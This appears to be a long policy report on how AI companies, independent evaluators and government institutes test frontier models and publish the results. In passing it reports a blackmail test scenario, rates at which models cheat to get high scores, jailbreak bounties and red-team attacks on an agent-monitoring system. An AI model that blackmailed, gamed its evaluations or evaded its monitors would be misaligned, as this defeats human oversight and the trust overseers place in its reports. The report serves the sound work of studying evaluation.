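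The companies seem to have learned more about their tests than about their models. OpenAI's graders at first scored the Claude models below o3 and o4-mini at resisting one set of jailbreaks. When staff read the transcripts, they concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one test, a prejudiced landlord asked what to say to applicants while staying within the law. The graders passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria such as credit history and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. The graders made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude. A competitor's model is useful for finding such errors because it behaves in ways that the test's designers did not expect.

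### Why the scores are hard to compare

Most companies design tests around the weaknesses of their own models. OpenAI's staff found the conversations for its instruction test by attacking particular OpenAI models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude's good score therefore shows that it resisted attacks designed for other models. An attacker who had studied Claude might have done better. Anthropic likewise built some scenarios around Claude's known problems, including one in which a model can resort to blackmail, and had to change them to work with OpenAI's reasoning models. In the modified blackmail scenario, o3 chose blackmail in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. Anthropic says these figures are not comparable with the others.

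Unfamiliar interfaces also caused problems. Anthropic's auditor described software tools to the models in a plain-text format developed for Claude instead of using OpenAI's own system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the tools in about 6 percent of conversations, often by writing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Anthropic thinks this hardly affected its results on misuse and sycophancy, but it complicated the tests that depended on tools. Anthropic also could not run tests that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, whereas OpenAI's report quotes Claude's reasoning at length.

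OpenAI put its own models at a disadvantage in a different way, by leaving out the "developer message" that businesses can use to give a model instructions through its API. Claude had no equivalent, and OpenAI wanted the comparison to be fair. In a test where the model has to tutor a student without giving away the answer, adding the message back raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. Leaving it out therefore made the results a less reliable guide to how the models would behave in a well-built product.

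No neutral referee chose the tests, checked the scores or decided what to publish. Anthropic gave no figures for deception and self-preservation because its auditor often failed to set up those scenarios properly. This is a good reason, but readers can't check it for themselves. A company might also judge a partner's models leniently because the partner is about to publish a report on that company's models. Some findings are evidence against this. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI corrected grading errors that had made its own models look better.

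The most serious limit was that the tested models had already been released. Bowman and colleagues took some comfort from this, because major surprises were unlikely in models that had been in use for a while. For the same reason, the tests were likely to find less than they would have before release. They also came too late to delay a launch.

### Withdrawn access and an unfinished agreement

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes, iAfrica reports. The allegation did not concern the safety tests, and both companies still published their reports. But the episode shows a problem for future tests, because a competitor would need to collect thousands of a model's answers either to test it thoroughly or to distill it. A company that wants to prevent copying therefore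 has reason to limit the access that testers need.

OpenAI later had a similar dispute, this time as the supplier. In August 2026 it told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. Reuters reported in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* that the companies reached a new agreement in December, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Rivals can evidently settle such disputes by contract when both earn money from the arrangement, but they have less reason to try when the dispute is over safety testing, which brings in no revenue.

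In 2025 both companies said they planned to expand joint testing, and Nicholas Carlini, one of Anthropic's testers, hoped it would become a regular practice. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had been negotiating a second round before that summer's security incidents and had come close to a deal. According to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean account of the report, their lawyers worked early in the year on a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers in each other's models. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to keep the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary, adds that the draft excluded unreleased models.

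It is unclear whether the companies concluded the agreement. A source cited by SBS did not know whether they had done so before the July attack on Hugging Face, and both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as continuing, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeated a second-hand claim that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. By early December there was no public evidence of a signed agreement or new results.

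Elon Musk has proposed a much wider scheme. Each company would give its competitors access to a model before release, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk : les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper* (2026). The competitors would run their own tests, particularly for deception and for help with biological or nuclear weapons, and could publish any problem that the developer failed to fix. The government would step in only if a company ignored serious warnings. Musk wants OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, several Chinese companies and his own xAI to take part. In mid-September he said his competitors had not accepted the idea, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

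The threats of publication and lawsuits would give Musk's scheme more force than the 2025 exercise had. Musk expects that if a company released a model despite a competitor's warning, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan uses this to argue against voluntary testing, since only the companies that join create written evidence of what they knew. He concludes that testing almost certainly has to be compulsory. That conclusion is too strong, because companies took part in the 2025 exercise voluntarily, though lawyers would probably worry more about tests done before a release.

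### What a repeatable version would need

A regular exercise would be most useful if it covered unreleased models. To keep rivals from learning too much about these models, a neutral laboratory could run the tests. South would send its tests to the laboratory, which would try them on North's new model and tell South only about dangerous failures. South's staff would not see the answers they would need to copy the model. But they also could not easily follow up an odd result, which is often how people find new problems. OpenAI has so far chosen independent evaluators over rivals for this kind of work, and in November 2026 it announced agreements with four of them for access to its internal models and systems (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

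Under the draft agreement, each tester promises to delete the other company's data. This makes copying harder, but a tester that has deleted the transcripts can't show how it reached its conclusions. Another advantage of a host is that it could keep the transcripts for anyone with a good reason to check them.

Developers should inspect the setup before another company tests their models. OpenAI's engineers could probably have spotted the problem with Anthropic's tool format in an afternoon. Developers should not see the test questions, though, because they could train the model to pass. OpenAI suggests that standard testing software would make future rounds easier and that government institutes are well placed to help.

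The companies would also need to agree in advance which tests to run and publish all the results, leaving out only dangerous details and genuine trade secrets. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because a company that hesitates to let an independent evaluator publish freely is unlikely to give a competitor more freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* reports that in early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this was not an accurate description of all its discussions.

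Bowman and colleagues expect joint evaluations to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because even well-designed ones take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They think companies can help more people by publishing their tests, as Anthropic has done with several. Anyone can then run the tests on any public model, though developers can also train on them, which makes good scores less meaningful over time.

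Independent testers can already compare public models from many companies. The start-up Gray Swan measured how often models cheated on a task to get a high score, with results reported around the start of December 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The best model had a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is only one kind of misbehaviour, but it suggests that if only OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models again, they could miss the models with the most problems.

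## What companies publish and what they keep secret

Most people outside the frontier developers have to rely on what the companies publish to learn how dangerous a model is. The documents for one model can run to hundreds of pages, but the developer decides most of what goes into them, and readers can check only part of it.

### What outsiders can check

| Document | What it contains | What an outsider can check | What stays out of reach |
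| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research paper | A method or finding, sometimes with code | Whether the result holds on models they can use | Findings the company chose not to publish |
| System card | Test results and safeguards for one new model | Whether the released model behaves as described | Tests on internal versions or with filters off |
| Safety framework | The dangers a company tests for and what it promises to do about them | Whether the promises have changed | Whether staff follow the procedures |
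| Risk report | The company's case that the risk from its models is acceptable | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence given | Whether the evidence is complete |

Companies sometimes disclose unexpected model behavior in system cards. Anthropic, for example, first reported Claude's occasional whistleblowing in the Claude 4 system card, as Bowman and colleagues mention. Researchers elsewhere could then look for the same behavior in other models.

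The test scores in these documents are harder to verify. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies test their main models extensively but often publish too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may remember the answers, so a good score on a safety test can overstate how safe the model is. Outsiders usually can't rebuild the model to check, because companies rarely release their training code (Help Net Security, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, 2026).

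If companies didn't publish their safety frameworks, they could lower their standards without outsiders noticing. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave no company more than a C+ for safety. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the institute's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. The grades are a matter of judgement, but anyone can compare two published versions of a framework to see whether the commitments have changed.

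### Has transparency declined?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure how much companies disclose. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. An indicator might be whether a company discloses the size of its training data or publishes the code and prompts for its risk tests. A company gets one point for each item it discloses, even if the facts are unflattering.

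The index team asked 23 companies to submit reports about their main model as of May 2025. Seven did. The team gathered the information itself for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, and left out the remaining ten. The average score was 40.69, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the latest fall as a real decline, but also mentions that the criteria changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made some of the others stricter. For instance, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

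The list of companies changed too. Four companies appeared for the first time in 2025 and averaged only 21.5 points. Without them, the overall average would have been about 49, so they account for almost half of the apparent fall.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2024, companies had used these reports to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A company that submits no report misses this chance to raise its score, which may partly explain why Mistral lost 37 points. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it submitted a report in both years.

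Some of the decline is real. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024. It did not do so in 2025, though it still had one of the highest scores.

The index is a weak guide to how much the public knows about the dangers of AI models, because only ten of its indicators directly cover a model's risks and built-in safeguards. A company could fail all ten and still score 90. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) that the team scored all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

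### Research that stays inside

No index can count studies that a company never mentions. In a report on Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, Bowman and colleagues wrote that much of the work on alignment tests, which look for harmful tendencies in a model, takes place inside companies and "either isn’t published or is published with significant delays". They added that this limits the exchange of ideas and lets blind spots develop.

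In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made its review of papers stricter and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. Some of the delayed work may be unrelated to safety, but the newspaper's sources also said that the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and Google DeepMind said its new rules preserved researchers' ability to publish.

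Published papers give some idea of what companies prefer to study in public. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five companies and six universities. The companies increasingly wrote about training and testing models before release, and less about problems that appear in use, such as bias. They may have studied these problems privately. They hold most of the data on how people use their products, and a paper that showed harm to customers could help someone sue them.

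Selective publication can mislead even when every paper is accurate. If a developer tries ten kinds of attack on a filter and publishes only the six that failed, readers will think the filter is much stronger than it is.

### Trade secrets

The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes steps to keep it secret. If a competitor steals a company's method for training a filter, the company can sue. If the company publishes the method, competitors may use it freely, and deleting the page doesn't restore the protection. The company can describe the method in confidence to a regulator or a partner without losing protection. But the law doesn't stop competitors from working out the method for themselves, which gives the company a reason to hide even small hints.

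Trade secrets can include failures, because a rival who knows about them saves money by not repeating them. A company can therefore plausibly claim protection for a list of safety methods that didn't work, even though other safety researchers would like to see it. A test result is not a trade secret just because it is embarrassing, but outsiders can't tell whether a result a company withholds is a trade secret or only embarrassing.

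### Findings that are dangerous to publish

The other main reason for secrecy is that some findings, known as information hazards, could help people do harm. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American governments' AI safety institutes should tell their foreign counterparts. Testing whether a model can do something dangerous often requires special techniques to draw the ability out, which criminals could also use. Leaked results could also lead hostile groups to lines of research they hadn't thought promising. Even work on safety can reveal how to build better systems, because making a model safer also makes it more reliable.

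Suppose North's testers give its model 40 problems in planning laboratory work. The problems are harmless, but solving them takes some of the same skills as making a dangerous virus. The model solves six. A tester then finds a way to divide each problem into steps and check them, and the model solves 28. Other testers need to know this, because they may have underestimated their own models. Rivals would also like to know, because drug companies will pay for a model that plans experiments well. And the method might help someone who wants to make the virus.

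| Part of the finding | Use to other testers | Value to rivals | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard tests understate this ability | Tells them to test harder | Low | Low |
| The score rises from 15 to 70 percent | Shows how large the error can be | Reveals how good North's model is | May attract attackers to the model |
| The method | Lets them repeat the test | Improves their products | Lets attackers draw out the same ability |
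| How North now blocks the method | Saves them work | Reveals how North's safeguards work | Helps attackers get round them |

North would lose almost nothing by publishing the fact that the tests don't work. If its lawyers keep the whole finding secret because the method is dangerous, other testers will go on trusting those tests.

### Publishing part of a finding

North could publish its report with the method redacted. Readers would learn the scores and know that something was missing. But they couldn't repeat the test, so they couldn't tell whether the model had improved or the graders had made a mistake, as OpenAI's graders did with Claude. The redactions would also show attackers where to look for sensitive details.

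North could publish only a summary, stating that its model "did not reach our threshold for serious biological risk". This protects almost all the sensitive details but leaves out how close the model came to the threshold. If the threshold was 75 percent, readers couldn't tell a worrying score of 70 from a reassuring score of 15. Summaries also let the company choose which results to mention.

North could wait six months before publishing anything. Delay works well for a flaw that companies can fix, such as the password trick. But North's laboratory method may stay dangerous as long as anyone has a model it works on, and nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. During the delay, legislators may vote on a bill without knowing about the finding, and customers may have switched to a newer model by the time anyone can check the old one.

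North could send the method to a few trusted testers and give everyone else a summary. But academics outside that group could not challenge the result, and each additional tester would raise the risk of a leak. If each tester independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with five testers and 64 percent with 50.

Thurnherr's proposal for the government institutes uses tiers too. The institutes would ask whether information might belong to a company, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, they would share it with all their counterparts. If either is yes, they would withhold it for now, or perhaps share it with one trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases individually. Results from tests before a model's release would be too sensitive to share until the release,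 but open to discussion afterwards.

This seems sensible, but the information everyone would get consists of standards, testing software, definitions of incidents and advice on running an institute, with no results about any particular model. Most countries would therefore learn how to look for dangers but not what the British and American testers had found.

**A trusted custodian.** North could give the full report to a government institute or a university laboratory, which would repeat the test and announce whether North's claims were true. This method preserves outside checking better than the others, but the public would have to trust the custodian's competence and independence, and thieves could steal the report from the custodian as well as from North. Thurnherr also warns that if an institute shares companies' information too widely, they may stop providing it unless the law compels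 them to. A custodian that depends on voluntary cooperation may therefore hesitate to criticise the companies it is checking.

These approaches work best together. North could immediately publish the warning that standard tests are unreliable, send the method to a custodian and a few other developers, and publish the scores once those developers had added safeguards.

### What the law requires companies to publish

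The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, made some of these voluntary publications mandatory. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and earned over $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

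| Requirement | Who receives it | What the company may leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California: safety framework | The public | Details that would reveal trade secrets or endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law requires it to withhold |
| California: report on each new model | The public | The same |
| California: summary of risks from internal use | The state's emergency office | Not published |
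| EU code: framework and model reports | The EU's AI Office | Published only as a summary, without commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken safeguards |
| EU AI Act: summary of training data | The public | Technical detail |

In California, a large developer's report on a new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. A company that finds that its model encourages users' delusions would probably not have to report this. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

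The California law lets a company redact only what is necessary for the reasons in the table. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. North could therefore black out its laboratory method, but would normally have to say that it had withheld a testing technique for public safety. This is better than giving no explanation, but readers still can't judge whether North needed to remove so much.

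A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Until then it must follow the old one, which gives it a reason to make vague promises, because specific ones are easier to break. Companies also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company under the strictest rules. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

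The final law does not require outside audits. An earlier version, described in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The late start would give the young AI-auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Without audits, the public depends on whistleblowers or the Attorney General to find out whether a published report is accurate.

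### Evidence on compliance

The clearest evidence concerns the training-data summaries that EU law requires. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed five summaries. Four passed, including one for Apertus, a Swiss model with openly published data, while the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. As of March 2026, the researchers had found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025, so some of the missing ones may not have been late. But all three companies had released new models since August 2025, and small teams had already shown that the task was manageable.

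Developers can release a model's weights without fully describing the data used to train it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

There is less evidence about the safety documents. In the transparency index, companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as their usage policies. This doesn't show that the code made them more open, because companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign, and the index used models from before the code existed. California's law may have had more effect on companies that had published little than on those that already issued long system cards, but testing this fairly would require comparing their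 documents from before and after the law took effect.

### Is secrecy overused?

Wang and colleagues think companies could probably tell the public more without harming their finances, reputation or security. In their study of the White House commitments, the 16 companies averaged 53 percent overall but only 17 percent on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 scored zero. These low scores are partly excusable, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help thieves and some of the companies hardly develop models. But a company can say that it has a programme to detect theft by its own staff without explaining how the programme works.

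Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI disclosed, and more. The two companies sell similar products to similar customers, so if Anthropic can publish a fact about its model and stay competitive, competition alone doesn't justify OpenAI keeping the same kind of fact secret. IBM's score of 95 is less persuasive, because IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models and so has fewer valuable secrets.

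Some of the excuses are weak. One company declined to take part in the index because it thought this sort of transparency unsuitable for companies that sell mainly to businesses, but the three highest scorers are all such companies. Another said its staff were too busy, which may have been true, but a company with the resources to train a large language model probably has enough to describe it too.

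Companies also have better arguments for secrecy. They cannot take back what they publish, so it makes sense to hold back when they are unsure, since they can still publish later. A rival may be able to work out a method by combining details that look harmless separately. Companies can also suffer for being frank, because a system card that describes blackmail in a simulation gets alarming headlines, while a competitor that publishes nothing gets none. Common publication duties would reduce this last problem, since every company would have to report its bad results.

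These arguments justify keeping particular details secret, but not leaving the decision entirely to the company, which bears most of the burden of disclosure and gets little of the benefit. The law doesn't provide for an independent review, but a reviewer could compare a sample of redacted reports with the full versions that California developers must keep, and see how often companies had removed dangerous details and how often they had removed embarrassing ones.

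## Access for academics and independent evaluators

A reviewer needs a company's permission to compare its redacted safety report with the full version. Most academics do not have this access and can test only the products anyone can buy. Independent evaluators are people or organizations outside a company that test its models or examine its safety practices. A few have recently negotiated internal access at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies decide what they can see, which limits what they can find out.

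### What each level of access can answer

Suppose North claims that its new coding model never hides its mistakes from users. An outsider could check this at five levels of access. Each level in the table lets the outsider answer a question that they couldn't answer at the level above it.

| Level | What the tester gets | What it can show about North's claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public product | The app, or paid access through the API | Whether the model hides mistakes in tasks a stranger sets |
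| Fewer safeguards | The same model without outside filters, and perhaps permission to train it further | Whether the model behaves well or the filters conceal its faults |
| Unreleased versions | Checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and models kept for internal use | When the habit began, and whether a model the public never sees has it |
| Model internals | The trained parameters and the activity inside the model as it works | Whether the model recognised the test and behaved well for that reason |
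| Company records and staff | Logs, monitoring systems, internal reports, interviews | Whether the model has hidden mistakes in real work, and whether anyone noticed |

The order isn't strict. Anyone can study the internals of an open-weight model without seeing a single company record.

Records matter most for rare failures. If the model hides a serious mistake once in 100,000 tasks, an academic who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. For a 95 percent chance, the academic would need to run about 300,000. But if North's engineers give the model 10 million tasks a month, the company's logs will contain about 100 new cases each month.

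Evaluators have gained these levels of access gradually. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, where the non-profit METR began, tested early versions of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its conclusion that it couldn't reliably judge the launch version unless it could test that version and train it further. Two years later OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of o3 and the launch candidates, according to its response in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

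Even a thorough test of a model's final version can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the behavior behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. Apollo specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers and gains work if companies accept this argument. The argument is still a good one, since a model can do damage inside a company months before its release.

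Some risks also depend more on the company than on the model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first risk report in 2025, the company gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models, information that testing through the API could not have provided. But METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying evidence out of its public report.

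### What stops academics

An academic testing whether a safeguard works has to try to break it, but most companies' terms of service forbid this. Abuse-detection systems can't easily distinguish researchers from criminals, so a researcher may lose their account. In 2023 and 2024 the artist Reid Southen tested whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced stills from films. Midjourney banned him, then banned the new accounts he opened to continue testing.

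Opening another account after a ban may also carry a legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and a company could argue that a ban withdraws that authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy may not cover someone who tests whether a model gives biased medical advice, because such bias is not a security flaw in the usual sense. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the copyright law against circumventing technical locks. The US Copyright Office refused in 2024, largely because it thought their problems came from the companies' control of their own platforms and not from that law. Lawsuits against academics over this kind of testing seem to be rare, so uncertainty about the law probably deters more people than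 the lawsuits do.

Cost is another obstacle. If each of the 300,000 tasks in the example cost $1, the study would cost $300,000, which is more than many research grants. Companies give some academics free credits, but they choose who gets them and can stop providing them.

Those who do get special access may have to accept confidentiality. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that would make a model answer a set of dangerous biology questions, and required participants to sign an agreement covering their prompts and findings. That is reasonable for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but the same terms would stop a researcher from publishing the harmless fact that the safeguards failed. Evaluators have faced similar limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentions earlier arrangements that required METR to submit some of its reports to companies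 for approval.

### A safe harbour and a shared channel for flaws

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), proposes that AI companies offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. The legal part is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith, protect users' privacy and responsibly report what they find. The technical part is a promise not to suspend their accounts for this work. To keep out impostors, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers. It would also have to explain suspensions and hear appeals.

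The legal promise carries little risk for a company, because it can still sue anyone who breaks the rules. The technical promise is riskier, because a vetted researcher, or a thief who stole the researcher's password, could use the account to extract dangerous instructions. A company could reduce this risk by watching such accounts closely instead of closing them, though some researchers would dislike that too.

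Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already ran programmes that rewarded outsiders for finding flaws, and some offered legal protection. Most of this protection concerned conventional security holes, such as a way to read another customer's data. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers couldn't fully rely on the protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have since paid selected testers to look for jailbreaks, which brings in more testers but doesn't protect researchers who weren't invited.

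Longpre, Klyman and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want researchers to describe flaws on a standard form, companies to accept reports about all kinds of flaws, and a coordination centre to pass each report to everyone affected. An academic who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may now have to find five addresses and write five reports, and some companies may reply that jailbreaks are outside their programme. With a centre, she would send one report, and the companies would have an agreed time to respond before she published.

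The centre would also give outsiders a way to reach companies that now exchange warnings privately through the Frontier Model Forum. But it would hold records of unrepaired flaws that criminals would want to steal, and it would need the authority to decide when a company had waited too long. In 2026, AI Frontiers complained that outside researchers lack effective channels, which suggests that no such arrangement yet works across the industry.

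### Tests by government institutes

Governments have more bargaining power than academics. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported. The agreements were voluntary. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its British counterpart has become the AI Security Institute.

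NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint test by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes. The model is long out of date, but the account shows how such a test works. Staff from both institutes had access to o1 before its release on 5 December 2024, for "a limited period" that NIST doesn't specify. They asked it questions, gave it software tools and tasks, and had scientists probe it by hand. Specialists from the National Security Agency and other bodies helped the US institute. OpenAI received the findings before the release, and the public got a summary on 18 December.

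The two institutes' hacking tests ranked o1 differently. On the American set of 40 challenges, o1 solved 45 percent and the best comparison model 35 percent, a difference of four challenges. On the British tasks at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36 percent and the best comparison model 46 percent. An institute testing alone might have published its ranking with more confidence than the result deserved. The version of o1 they tested also made errors when using tools, which the testers had to work around, and NIST makes no claim about other versions.

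The public summary left out the British institute's findings on biology, which the institute chose not to publish. It included the American findings, which were generally comparable to those for earlier models.

Opinions differ on what the institutes should tell each other. They belong to an international network whose members promised to share results and tools "as appropriate", so each can decide what to share. Thurnherr proposes tiers of information that would keep most test results out of automatic exchange, but also gives reasons for sharing more. If institutes agree on the evidence, companies face fewer conflicting demands, and a careless developer has fewer lenient countries to move to. Sharing can also help small institutes avoid repeating work.

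Besides leaks and the loss of companies' cooperation, Thurnherr warns that institutes that share everything may all come to use the same methods and miss the same things. The o1 results support this worry, since the disagreement emerged only because the British and Americans had built separate tests. Sharing conclusions while keeping some tests separate would avoid the problem.

Close allies already share more than the wider network does. In June 2024 the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the Americans, as Thurnherr's scheme would allow. A country without its own frontier developer depends on the judgement of two governments that want to stay on good terms with their own developers.

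### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, who have continuing, employee-like access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed on 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. These terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a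 Reuters report. Anthropic had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish but reportedly became more open during the talks.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to similar redactions.

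OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November, with four research labs: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator and host | Time or staff | Subject | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, with limited redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control of themselves or their successors | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using what staff say |
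| METR at OpenAI | Time not announced | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's tests for harmful tendencies | Nothing about models that stay internal |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Time not announced | The internal workings of models during training | Some lessons, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

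OpenAI will give Apollo code, training data, records of the model's reasoning and rewards, and the ability to question intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not simply because it is unflattering. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) particularly emphasizes Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

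Conversations with staff are more restricted. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. These rules therefore give an engineer no safe way to tell an outsider quietly about a problem.

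Critics concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the four projects but objected that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

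The critics are right about the promise, because an employee can follow a surprising result into another team's files, while OpenAI's assessors mostly have to stay within a subject agreed beforehand. A narrow study can still be valuable. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, which OpenAI could then repair, and METR published the results in October.

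Outside reviews have also reached the public. NPR reports that METR's November review of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year by then, so those calls can't be attributed entirely to embedding. It is also too early to say whether an embedded evaluator has changed a decision about releasing a model.

### How independent are the evaluators?

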